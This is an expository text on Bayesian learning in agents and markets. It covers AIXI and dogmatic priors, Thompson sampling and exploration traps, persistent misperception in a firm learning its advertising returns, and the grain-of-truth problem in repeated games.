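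A true hypothesis keeps its probability here for almost the same reason as before. Once the agent has chosen an action, the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability cannot grow on average, because the mixture's probabilities for the possible percepts add up to at most 1. This holds for every action, so it also holds when the agent chooses at random. Leike uses this fact in a proof about agents that act on one policy's history while learning about others.

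Ville's inequality therefore gives the same lower bound on the true hypothesis's posterior probability under any policy, even if the agent chooses every action to make that hypothesis look improbable.

### Forecasts that are right about the actions taken

A weaker form of merging still holds for any fixed policy. Combining the policy with the true environment gives one probability distribution over whole histories, and combining it with the mixture gives another. The second still dominates the first, because the policy contributes the same factors to both. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem therefore applies, and the agent's forecasts of everything that will happen under this policy almost surely converge to the true probabilities.

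The agent also learns how much reward to expect. Agents usually discount later rewards, so a reward k rounds ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round has a value of 1. Leike shows that a policy's values under two forecasts differ by at most the largest difference between the probabilities the forecasts assign to any event. Since that difference tends to zero, the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value.

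This guarantee is on-policy, meaning it covers only the actions the agent takes. The agent may be permanently wrong about every other action.

### An agent that never finds out

Suppose an agent has a familiar action that gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. If it ever takes a different action, it receives a fixed reward in every round from then on, whatever it does. That reward is 1 in the true environment and 0 in the only other environment it considers. The agent assigns a prior probability of 0.3 to the true environment and 0.7 to the other.

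Deviating is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 to the agent, and the familiar action is worth 0.5. Both hypotheses predict the familiar rewards with certainty, so the agent learns nothing from those rewards and its posterior on the truth stays at exactly 0.3. It therefore never deviates, however patient it is. It forecasts its own rewards perfectly but earns half of what it could have.

The agent's choice is reasonable given its prior. In the rival environment, deviating is a trap, an action whose bad consequences cannot be undone. If the agent could return to the familiar action after one round without reward, trying the other action would be worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5γ. This exceeds 0.5 whenever γ is above about 0.57, so a moderately patient agent would try it and discover the truth. (A less patient one would not, so an agent can fail to learn even without traps.)

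### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's prior over computable environments with this kind of planning. The resulting agent, AIXI, takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture. To find that action, it considers every percept that might follow, the best action after each one, and so on.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) present AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. They call it optimal in the sense that it earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, though not the highest possible reward in every environment. This average is also the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score by definition.

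AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. An action likely to yield useful information can lead to higher rewards later, and its expected value already includes those rewards. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. The trap example shows that such an agent may never start exploring, even though it is far from certain.

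No program can compute AIXI. According to Leike, it is even harder to approximate than Solomonoff's forecasts, because a program may never determine whether two actions are exactly tied. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this difficulty, and a program can approximate such an agent in the limit. AIXI's list of environments is also limited to computable ones, so it cannot include a world that contains AIXI.

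### The dogmatic prior

The prior in the trap example happened to be unlucky, but someone could also choose a bad prior deliberately. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for almost any computable policy, someone could choose a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture and a computable policy, such as "always press the left button", and uses them to define a punishing environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as the mixture. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. A program can approximate the environment's probabilities from below, so it is already on Solomonoff's list.

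The new prior puts most of its weight, say 99 per cent, on the punishing environment and leaves the rest with the ordinary mixture. The agent could test the threat only by deviating from the policy. Until it does, the two parts give every percept the same probability, so the odds between them stay at 99 to 1 however much data arrives.

The agent expects a deviation to be worth at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. It will therefore press the left button as long as the expected value of doing so under the ordinary mixture is more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because the threat of punishment makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy. By making the threat strong enough, they can bring AIXI's value in every environment as close as they like to that of the chosen policy. The agent might eventually deviate, but only so far in the future that discounting makes the difference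 negligible.

For instance, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third digit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third of the digits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The same prior would do little harm to a learner that only forecasts. Every environment keeps at least one per cent of its former weight, so Solomonoff's limit on total squared error rises by at most ln(100), or about 4.6. This is equivalent to making a program for the ordinary language only about seven bits longer. A forecaster eventually sees enough data to make up for a bad prior, but a bad prior can prevent an agent from ever collecting that data.

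Leike and Hutter also describe a universal prior that makes AIXI indifferent between all policies if only a fixed number of rounds count toward its total reward. Suppose the agent has two actions. In the language behind this prior, every program begins with one bit for each of those rounds, and each bit determines whether the program swaps the two actions in that round. All combinations of swaps are equally probable, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does.

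Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that such languages are unnatural choices, but they point out that no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some reference language still leaves the reference language to be chosen. Genewein and colleagues say that the choice of language may matter in practice, although people often consider it irrelevant in the limit. It is irrelevant in the limit for forecasting, but it can still matter for an agent, because the dogmatic prior's effect need not fade as data accumulate.

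### Which claims of optimality remain

Even a sensible prior doesn't guarantee enough exploration. Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal agent (one that maximizes expected reward under its prior) eventually acts optimally in every computable environment. Leike's version of the proof relies on the fact that a true hypothesis keeps its probability.

The agent eventually stops exploring in an environment where a safe action gives reward 1/2 and exploring leads to a run of zero rewards long enough to cover nearly all of the agent's discounted future. If the agent explored infinitely often, the true value of its policy at the times it explored would tend to zero, and by on-policy merging, so would its own estimate of that value. But the environment is deterministic, so the environment's posterior probability never falls below its prior weight w. The agent therefore always expects at least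 w/2 from playing safe, which contradicts an estimate that tends to zero.

A second environment is identical up to that point, but in it exploring afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same data, so it never explores again and receives 1/2 per round instead of 1, even though the true environment keeps its weight throughout.

The claims that AIXI performs well in general fared as follows.

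| Claim about AIXI | What later work showed |
|---|---|
| No other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in one (Pareto optimality) | True, but equally true of every policy |
| It has the highest average reward over all computable environments | True only if the average uses AIXI's own prior |
| Its value approaches the best attainable in every computable environment | False for every prior |
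| The same, if its list contains only certain environments without traps and it becomes ever more patient | True |
| It comes to forecast the results of its own policy correctly | True |

Pareto optimality turned out to be trivial because every policy is Pareto optimal. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, Leike and Hutter find a history after which the two policies act differently. They construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The second policy does worse in this environment, so it cannot be at least as good as the first in every environment.

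The second claim depends just as heavily on the prior. An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores close to the minimum on the ordinary Legg-Hutter measure, and a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum on a suitably altered measure. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of language. This is consistent with the account by Genewein and colleagues, who claim optimality only under the prior.

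The fourth claim covers environments with finitely many states, where the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always reach any state. If the agent's horizon grows without limit, it always has enough time ahead to explore all the states again from scratch, so no prior can keep it on a bad policy forever.

### Thompson sampling

An agent can overcome the dogmatic prior by sometimes acting on hypotheses it considers improbable. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does this by drawing a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting for a time as if it were true. The agent then updates and draws again. In Leike's version, the agent acts on each hypothesis it draws for a period that carries nearly all the weight its discounting gives to the future.

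In the trap example, each draw has a 0.3 probability of picking the true environment, in which case the agent deviates and earns 1 forever. Otherwise the draw picks the rival, and the agent takes the familiar action and learns nothing, so the next draw has the same probabilities. After ten draws, the chance that the agent has deviated is 97 per cent.

This works in general because the posterior on the truth almost surely stays above some positive number, so the agent keeps drawing the truth from time to time. Leike explains informally how the agent finds evidence against rival hypotheses. If a rival predicts more reward than the agent can get, acting on it brings less reward than predicted, which counts against it. If a rival predicts too little, the evidence against it comes when the agent draws a better hypothesis and earns more than the rival predicted.

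The exact guarantee concerns the gap between the highest value that any policy could achieve from the agent's present situation and the value of the agent's own policy from there. Leike proves that for every environment on a countable list, the expected gap under Thompson sampling tends to zero, a property called asymptotic optimality in mean. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to tend to zero with probability 1, while weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time tend to zero with probability 1.

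Thompson sampling doesn't achieve the strong version. In Leike's counterexample, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the agent can test an alternative by taking another action twice in a row. In the true environment, the test never gives a reward. But for every round k, the list also includes an environment in which the test starts to give a reward after round k. The agent can never rule out the environments whose k it hasn't reached, so it runs the test infinitely often. Each time, after the first of the two steps, it would do better to return to the safe action. With γ = 0.9, the gap at those moments is at least 0.045. The expected gap still tends to zero because the tests become rarer.

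Other agents come closer to the strong version or reach it. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, which rules out AIXI. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) avoids this limit with an agent called Inq, which explores at random and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded.

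Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, keeps a mixture of hypotheses about its own future rewards after each action, instead of modeling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest forecast reward, and acts at random at a fixed rate. Its gap almost surely ends up below any chosen positive number if its settings are right and its prior contains a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth condition is harder to meet here, because the true hypothesis about the agent's rewards depends on how the agent behaves.

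### When exploring is fatal

Suppose the rival in the trap example is the true environment, so that deviating gives a reward of 0 forever. The Thompson sampling agent has the same prior and sees the same familiar rewards, so after ten draws it again has a 97 per cent chance of having deviated. Under its own prior, its expected long-run reward is only 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the agent that never deviates.

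Thompson sampling still counts as asymptotically optimal in this case, because the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation. Once the agent is in the trap, no policy earns any reward.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this problem is general. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if a situation that a program can recognize keeps recurring, and some fixed computable plan would cause the event from there with at least some fixed positive probability. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction, since people and advanced machines normally can.

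The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach the maximum of 1, because an agent that already earned nearly the maximum would have no reason to explore. Under this assumption, the agent has to try every such plan infinitely often. For any plan, some computable environment matches everything seen so far but will reward the plan generously from now on, and an agent that had given up on the plan would miss this reward. If each attempt carries a one per cent risk of destruction, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred attempts and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand.

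This result applies to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. An agent that starts with reliable knowledge of which actions are dangerous doesn't need to test them, but it loses the guarantee in environments where that knowledge is wrong. Cohen and colleagues propose having a mentor explore instead, and they guarantee only that the agent will perform at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

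### Environments that no agent can learn

For some lists of environments, no agent can reliably do well in all of them. Leike gives an example from Hutter with two environments and two actions. In the first environment, taking action A in the first round leads to a reward of 1 forever, and taking B leads to 0 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Whatever probability an agent gives to A, it has at least an even chance of getting 0 forever in one of the two environments.

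The agent learns which environment it is in from the first reward, so its posterior on the truth jumps to 1 after a single round. The difficulty is that by then it can no longer use what it has learned.

Agents can do much better if their mistakes become easy to repair. Leike calls an environment recoverable if, as time passes, an agent that switches from bad actions to the best policy loses less and less compared with one that followed the best policy from the start. In such an environment, under mild conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per round tends to zero.

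A Bayes-optimal agent can also succeed if its list of environments is learnable, meaning that sufficiently patient agents can achieve a loss close to zero in every environment on the list. Take a policy that does this. Its average loss under the prior is also close to zero, and the Bayes-optimal agent's average loss is no larger. The true environment contributes its prior weight times the agent's loss there to that average, so

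loss in the true environment ≤ average loss ÷ prior weight of the truth

If the truth has a prior weight of 0.01 and the agent's average loss under the prior is 0.0001, the agent loses at most 0.01 in the true environment. In the trap example, no policy has a small loss in both environments, because trying the alternative loses 0.5 in one and keeping to the familiar action loses 0.5 in the other. If the agent can return to the familiar action after one round, trying the alternative loses at most 0.5 × (1 − γ), which tends to zero as the agent becomes more patient.

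## A firm that learns how sales respond to its own advertising

A firm that sets an advertising budget every month can change it the next month, so it faces no traps. Suppose it also has a correct model of how sales depend on advertising, and a prior that rules nothing out. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that such a firm still generally does not learn the truth, even in the long run.

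Their model is a straight line with noise:

sales = intercept + slope × advertising + noise

The intercept is what the firm would sell on average without advertising, and the slope is the extra sales from each unit of advertising. The noise is an independent draw each month from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The firm knows all this except the values of the intercept and slope. Its prior over those two values is a normal distribution that gives every possible pair a positive density.

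The firm's payoff is its sales minus the cost of advertising, which is half the square of the budget. If the firm knew the slope, its best budget would equal the slope. A firm that cares only about the current month therefore sets its budget equal to its current estimate of the slope, as long as this lies within its spending limits.

### Why the firm's own choices stop teaching it

A firm that always spends the same amount learns its average sales at that budget, but it can't tell how much of them it owes to advertising. To learn the slope, it has to vary the budget. Let D be the gap between the next budget and the average of past budgets, and let V be the precision of the firm's belief about the slope, meaning one over its posterior variance. Once the firm has many observations, Bayes's rule gives

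new V ≈ V + D²

change in the slope estimate ≈ D × prediction error ÷ new V

where the prediction error is actual sales minus expected sales. (The exact formulas multiply D² in the first line and D in the second by n ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of observations so far, counting the prior as equivalent to some number of them.)

Suppose V is 4 and sales are 1 higher than expected. If the budget was 1 above its past average, V rises to 5 and the slope estimate rises by 0.2. If the budget was only 0.1 above the average, V rises to 4.01 and the slope estimate rises by about 0.025. If the budget equalled the average, neither changes, and the firm attributes the whole surprise to the intercept.

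The firm sets its budget equal to its slope estimate, so both change by the same amount. In the second case, the gap grows from 0.1 to about 0.125. If sales had been 1 lower than expected, it would have shrunk to about 0.075. Each month therefore multiplies the gap by roughly 1 + (prediction error ÷ V). This factor averages 1, but a rise of a quarter followed by a fall of a quarter leaves the gap at 94 per cent of its original size. After a hundred such pairs, it would be less than 0.2 per cent of its original size. As the gap shrinks, sales figures also become less informative, so they change the estimate and the next budget less.

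Kaji and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks fast enough for the sum of its squares to be finite, so V approaches a finite limit and the total information stays finite. This needs proof because the shrinking slows down as V grows. If V were 100, a typical rise and fall would reduce the gap by only 0.01 per cent.

They also show that if V grew without limit, the firm's estimates would converge to the truth. If V stays finite, the budget and both estimates still converge, and the firm correctly forecasts its average sales at the final budget. But its final belief about the slope is a normal distribution with positive variance, and its final estimate is the centre of that distribution. Given everything the firm will ever see, the probability that the true slope exactly equals this estimate is zero, so the estimate is almost surely wrong.

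### Beliefs that produce no surprises

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) named the resting points of such a process. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner's action is best given its belief, and the belief fits the data produced by that action as well as any available hypothesis. They measure fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Their definition also covers learners whose hypotheses are all false, but this firm's model includes the truth, which fits perfectly, so an equilibrium belief must also fit perfectly at the budget the firm chooses.

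Suppose that the true intercept and slope are both 10. A firm that is certain the intercept is a and the slope is b spends b, expects sales of a + b², and on average gets 10 + 10b. Expected and average sales are equal when a = 10 + 10b − b², and every point (a, b) on this curve is an equilibrium.

| Belief (intercept, slope) | Budget | Average sales, expected and actual | Average payoff | Sales expected at a budget of 10 |
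|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10), the truth | 10 | 110 | 60 | 110 |
| (19, 9) | 9 | 100 | 59.5 | 109 |
| (35, 5) | 5 | 60 | 47.5 | 85 |
| (−14, 12) | 12 | 130 | 58 | 106 |

A firm with the belief (19, 9) spends 9, expects sales of 100 and gets 100 on average. It takes its payoff of 59.5 to be the best possible, although a budget of 10 would bring 60. A firm with the belief (35, 5) earns only 47.5. It thinks it would sell a lot without advertising and that advertising achieves little. It would discover its mistake if it spent 10 for a month, since sales would be about 110 instead of the 85 it expects, but it sees no reason to try.

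### When a smooth rule fails to learn

The main theorem of Part I applies to any rule that chooses the budget from the firm's current belief, whether or not the rule maximizes anything. It requires the budget to change smoothly with the belief when the firm is nearly certain. The budget must also respond to changes in belief that sales at the current budget could not reveal. For example, the beliefs (19, 9) and (10, 10) both predict sales of 100 at a budget of 9, but a firm that moved from the first to the second would raise its budget to 10.

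Under these conditions, and for any normal prior with positive variance in every direction, the firm has probability zero of learning the truth completely. For almost every true pair of coefficients, its slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability 1. The theorem also covers coefficients for which the firm ends up at one of its spending limits. In the advertising example, it leaves out only those pairs whose slope exactly equals a limit.

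The firm's response to its beliefs is what makes the gap shrink, even though a firm that responds more would seem likely to vary its budget more. Suppose a firm always chose the budget at which it expected sales of 100. It would spend 9 whether it believed (19, 9) or (10, 10), so it would violate the second condition. Kaji and colleagues analyse a rule of this kind with a sales target of zero, and show that if the prior is concentrated near a suitable truth, the firm learns that truth with probability close to one. Its small corrections towards the target also die out, but so slowly that the sum of their squares is infinite.

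"Almost every" allows exceptions with a total area of zero, as in Doob's theorem, so the result doesn't settle what happens when the truth is exactly (10, 10). Kaji and colleagues simulated that case for 2,000 firms with spending limits of 0 and 20. All the firms had the same prior, centred on the truth, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 for the slope. After 5,000 periods, their estimates lay very close to the curve of equilibria and had practically stopped moving. The intercept estimate was too high for 56 per cent of the firms and too low for 44 per cent, only because the noise differed between firms.

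A separate theorem shows that if a firm's prior is sufficiently concentrated near a wrong equilibrium such as (35, 5), its estimates stay nearby forever with probability as close to one as desired. Earlier work by Heidhues and co-authors had obtained a similar result for a decision maker who never doubts a mistaken view of their own ability, which corresponds to the intercept. The firm here can revise both the intercept and the slope. The theorem is more troubling for smaller errors, because "sufficiently concentrated" is a demanding condition when the error is this large. Even with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the slope, the true slope of 10 would be ten standard deviations from the firm's estimate of 5.

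### What happens to the true hypothesis

The firm never rejects the truth. Suppose its slope estimate settles at 9 and V settles at 1. Its final belief about the slope then has a density of 0.40 at 9 and 0.24 at the true value of 10. The firm knows exactly what its average sales are at a budget of 9, so it puts all its probability on pairs of intercept and slope for which intercept + 9 × slope = 100. These include both its estimate, (19, 9), and the truth, (10, 10).

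The exact truth has prior probability zero here, so the proof that a true hypothesis keeps its probability doesn't apply. The probability density at the truth does survive, which is a close counterpart. However, the firm's beliefs don't concentrate on the truth, even though its sales forecasts are right for the budget it chooses.

If the firm gave the true hypothesis positive prior probability, that hypothesis would keep its probability, but this might not fix the problem. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one example, a customer offered price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. At a price of 1, both probabilities are one half, so a sale is no evidence for either curve.

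If the seller gives the second curve a probability of 2/3, the price that maximizes expected revenue from the next customer is exactly 1. The seller learns nothing by charging 1, so it charges every later customer the same price. The posterior on the true curve stays at 1/3 if the first curve is true and at 2/3 if the second is. The seller earns 0.50 per customer, while the best price would earn about 0.54 under the first curve or 0.53 under the second. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who considers only the next customer often ends up at such an uninformative price.

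### A firm that values information

These firms ignore how learning now could help them in later months. A more far-sighted firm might experiment by spending more or less than the amount it currently thinks best. In the companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show that this firm also fails to learn the truth if it discounts future payoffs at all.

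A rough calculation for the advertising example shows why. A budget that is wrong by some amount costs the firm half the square of that amount each month, so the expected monthly loss from not knowing the slope is half the variance of the firm's belief about it. Suppose the firm has been spending what it thinks is the best amount, and considers changing the budget by a small amount d for one month. The change costs d²/2. It also raises V by about d², which lowers the variance by about d²/V² and so saves the firm about d²/(2V²) in every later month.

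With a monthly discount factor of γ, these savings together are worth γ/(1 − γ) times the monthly saving. The experiment pays only if V² is below γ/(1 − γ), however small d is. With γ = 0.99, the firm should stop experimenting when V reaches about 10, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32 for the slope. With γ = 0.9999, it should stop at a standard deviation of about 0.1. A more patient firm learns more, but every firm with γ below one reaches a point where further experiments cost more than they save.

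The full proof is harder because an optimal policy may not be smooth. The best budget may jump when the belief changes slightly, or several budgets may be equally good and the firm may choose among them at random. Kaji and colleagues prove that near certainty, every optimal budget is very close to one that a smooth rule would choose. The difference is at most proportional to the square of the remaining uncertainty about average sales plus the current gap, which is too small to stop the gap from shrinking.

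Their theorem holds for every γ below one, every normal prior with positive variance in every direction, and every optimal policy. For almost every truth that meets its conditions, the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability 1. The conditions are that the payoff is smooth in the budget and that someone who knew the truth would have a single best budget. If that budget lies between the spending limits, the payoff must curve downwards there and depend on expected sales. If it lies at a limit, the payoff must be rising towards that limit. In the advertising example, these conditions again exclude only slopes equal to a limit.

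A policy that has any chance of learning such truths completely is therefore not optimal for any γ below one. The firm can work this out in advance, so it must be certain that it will never find the exact slope, even though it is following an optimal policy. This differs from the case of a Bayesian who only observes, who by Doob's theorem must often be certain of finding the truth.

How much this costs the firm depends on its patience. By the same rough calculation, a firm with γ = 0.99 that stops experimenting when V is about 10 expects its remaining uncertainty to cost it only about 0.05 a month. Larger errors can persist when the firm is impatient. Kaji and colleagues simulated firms with γ = 0.6 when the true intercept and slope were both 1. After 1,000 periods, the median slope estimate was 0.53 among firms that started at 0.5, and 1.36 among firms that started at 1.5. The true slope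 was only one standard deviation from either starting estimate. But V started at 4 in both groups, and by the rough calculation experiments stop being worthwhile at about 1.2 when γ = 0.6, so these firms had little reason to experiment.

### The exception of infinite patience

The conflict disappears if the firm cares only about its average payoff over an unlimited future. It could move its budget by 1 in months 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and spend its best guess in the others. In a million months it would run a thousand experiments, which would cost about 500 in total. Its remaining errors would cost about another 1,000, so the average loss would be about 0.0015 a month. This average tends to zero while V grows without limit.

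Kaji and colleagues prove that any policy achieves the best possible average payoff if its total loss grows more slowly than the number of periods. Researchers often judge Thompson sampling and similar methods by this standard. It doesn't account for when the losses occur, which matters to a firm that discounts the future, because the firm pays for experiments now and benefits from them later.

### How this goes beyond earlier results

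*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future profits. Even a seller who follows an optimal policy may stop learning too soon, settling on an inferior price and never identifying the best one. McLennan (1984) showed that this can also happen with a continuous range of prices, using two demand curves that cross.

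Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), in *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, studied straight-line models like the firm's, without requiring a normal prior. They proved that beliefs and actions converge under an optimal policy, but that the beliefs need not converge to the truth. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, had found that complete learning is optimal in some problems and not in others. These results left open how often learning fails. Kaji and colleagues show that, in their model, learning fails with probability 1 for almost every truth.

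Experiments can still be useful. In *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation*, Wieland computed optimal policies numerically for a similar straight-line problem. In the simulations, learners who ignored the value of information often had lasting errors, but those who experimented optimally very rarely did. This is compatible with the theorems, because an estimate can stay wrong forever and still be close enough to the truth that the error has little effect.

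### What outside data would change

The theorems assume that the firm learns only from its own sales at the budgets it chooses. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, compulsory experiments, competitors' actions or natural variation could change the conclusion. In the formula for V, a single market study adds a fixed amount, which makes the final error smaller on average but doesn't remove it. If head office forced the firm to spend 1 more than its past average in one month out of every hundred, V would grow without limit and the firm would learn the truth.

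Changing circumstances can have the same effect. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study learners who never experiment and have a finite number of options. Such a learner can get stuck on a "decoy", a false hypothesis whose best option is actually inferior but yields exactly the payoff the hypothesis predicts. When payoffs also depend linearly on circumstances that vary enough from round to round, the learner succeeds without deliberate experiments.

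A firm could also change which data it uses to form its estimates. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, consider decision makers who estimate an unknown number by least squares and then act as if the estimate were exact. Such estimates can settle at a wrong value, and the usual remedy is to force some experiments. Keskin and Zeevi show that decision makers can avoid the problem without forced experiments if they estimate from a carefully chosen window of observations instead of the whole history. A Bayesian firm that believes its coefficients are fixed would not discard old data in this way.

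## Two Bayesian players who must predict each other

Unlike the firm, which tries to learn coefficients that stay the same whatever it does, a player in a game faces an opponent who is also learning. In a repeated game, two players choose actions at the same time, see each other's actions, collect their payoffs and play again, without end. Game theorists call a policy a strategy. Each player's environment consists of the rules of the game and the other player's strategy.

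A hypothesis can describe an opponent who keeps changing tactics, because it can include any dependence on the past. But it is difficult to get the right hypothesis onto a player's list of hypotheses. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff under their own prior, so each player's strategy depends on their beliefs about the other. If Ann adds cleverer opponents to her list, her own best strategy becomes cleverer too, and Bob's list may no longer contain it.

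The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses. If Ann and Bob give positive weight to every strategy in such a class, each can play an optimal strategy that the other has given positive weight.

### What a grain of truth would achieve

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by switching while the others keep theirs. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can raise it by more than ε this way.

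In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. The players know their own payoffs, see every action and maximize their expected discounted payoff, but they need not know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational. Their forecasts of all future play almost surely become accurate, and for every positive ε, play eventually resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

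The accurate forecasts follow from the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, and Kalai and Lehrer need only its weaker premise of absolute continuity. Accurate forecasts are not enough for an equilibrium, because Ann may still be wrong about what Bob would do after an action she never takes. Kalai and Lehrer therefore construct a new pair of strategies that leads to almost the same play. If Ann departs from her new strategy, Bob's new strategy has him respond as she had expected, and likewise if Bob departs from his. Neither can gain much by departing, so the new pair is an approximate equilibrium. Mistaken fears about how the other would respond can therefore keep the players in an equilibrium that is bad for both.

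### A class that works: grim strategies in the prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. For every round t, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until round t and defects from then on. It also contains a strategy that never defects first. All of these strategies defect forever once either player has defected.

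The class contains a best response to any mixture of these strategies. After the first defection the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too. A player therefore only has to choose when to defect first, if at all, and the class contains a strategy for each choice.

For example, suppose Ann discounts each round by a factor of 0.9. In her prior, she gives a probability of 95 per cent to Bob defecting from round 10 and nearly all the rest to his never defecting first. Counting from round 9, she expects a total of 13 if she defects at once and about 12 if she never defects first, so she defects in round 9. If that probability were only 40 per cent, she would do best never to defect first. Whatever the priors, the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, and with this discount factor both outcomes are equilibria.

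However, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that adding tit-for-tat to the class can leave a player's best response outside it. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action. A player who has provoked a defection may now do best to cooperate again for a round, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, and to give up if cooperation does not resume. No strategy in the enlarged class does this.

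### Matching pennies and the missing strategy

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 from Ann if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium, even when the game is repeated, is for both to choose by tossing a fair coin in every round.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers players who each allow for three strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair toss every round. If Bob used one of the three, Ann would learn to predict him. But none of the three is a best response to a belief that gives them all positive weight. If Bob shows heads first, for example, Ann can rule out "always tails" and should show heads next. One optimal strategy for her is therefore to copy Bob's first action in every later round. Similarly, one optimal strategy for Bob is to show the opposite of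 Ann's first action in every later round.

Suppose both start with a prior weight of one third on each strategy, and both happen to show heads in the first round.

| Round | Ann shows | Bob shows | Ann's probability that Bob shows heads | Bob's probability that Ann shows heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | 0.5 | 0.9 |
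| 10 | Heads | Tails | 0.5 | 0.999 |

When Bob plays tails in round 2, Ann rules out "always heads" and becomes certain that he is tossing a fair coin. She loses every round from then on and regards each loss as bad luck. Since she expects both of her actions to earn zero on average, she has no reason to change. She gave Bob's actual strategy a prior probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise it.

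Enlarging the class does not solve the problem. Suppose each player is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and has a smooth prior over that probability. The best response is to show whichever side currently has the better odds, so neither player uses a fixed probability, contrary to the other's belief. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003; published in *Econometrica* in 2005), Nachbar remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the opponent.

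### Nachbar's evil twins

Nachbar shows that three requirements conflict in a large family of repeated games. First, each player must be able to learn to predict, in nearly all rounds, every strategy that they consider for the opponent. Second, each player must have a best response, or an arbitrarily close approximation to one, among the strategies that the opponent considers for them. Third, the classes of strategies that the players consider must be diverse in two ways.

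The diversity condition has two parts. First, if Ann's class contains a deterministic strategy, Bob's must contain versions of it with the actions relabelled, such as one that shows tails whenever hers shows heads. Second, if a class contains a strategy that randomizes, it must also contain a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability. Classes defined by a limit on complexity, such as all strategies that a computer program can carry out, usually meet both parts.

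The proof pairs each deterministic strategy for Ann in matching pennies with an "evil twin", a strategy for Bob that works out what Ann will show and shows the opposite. If Bob played the twin and Ann learned to predict him, she would expect to lose every round, even though she could break even by tossing a coin. Under her strategy she would keep playing the losing moves, so it cannot be a best response to beliefs that allow her to learn the twin. Diversity puts the twin in Bob's class, so no deterministic strategy in Ann's class is optimal. Randomizing does not help, because a random strategy is optimal only if every deterministic strategy it might end up following is optimal. Like Putnam's diagonal argument, the proof uses a player's own rule to construct a case in which that rule fails.

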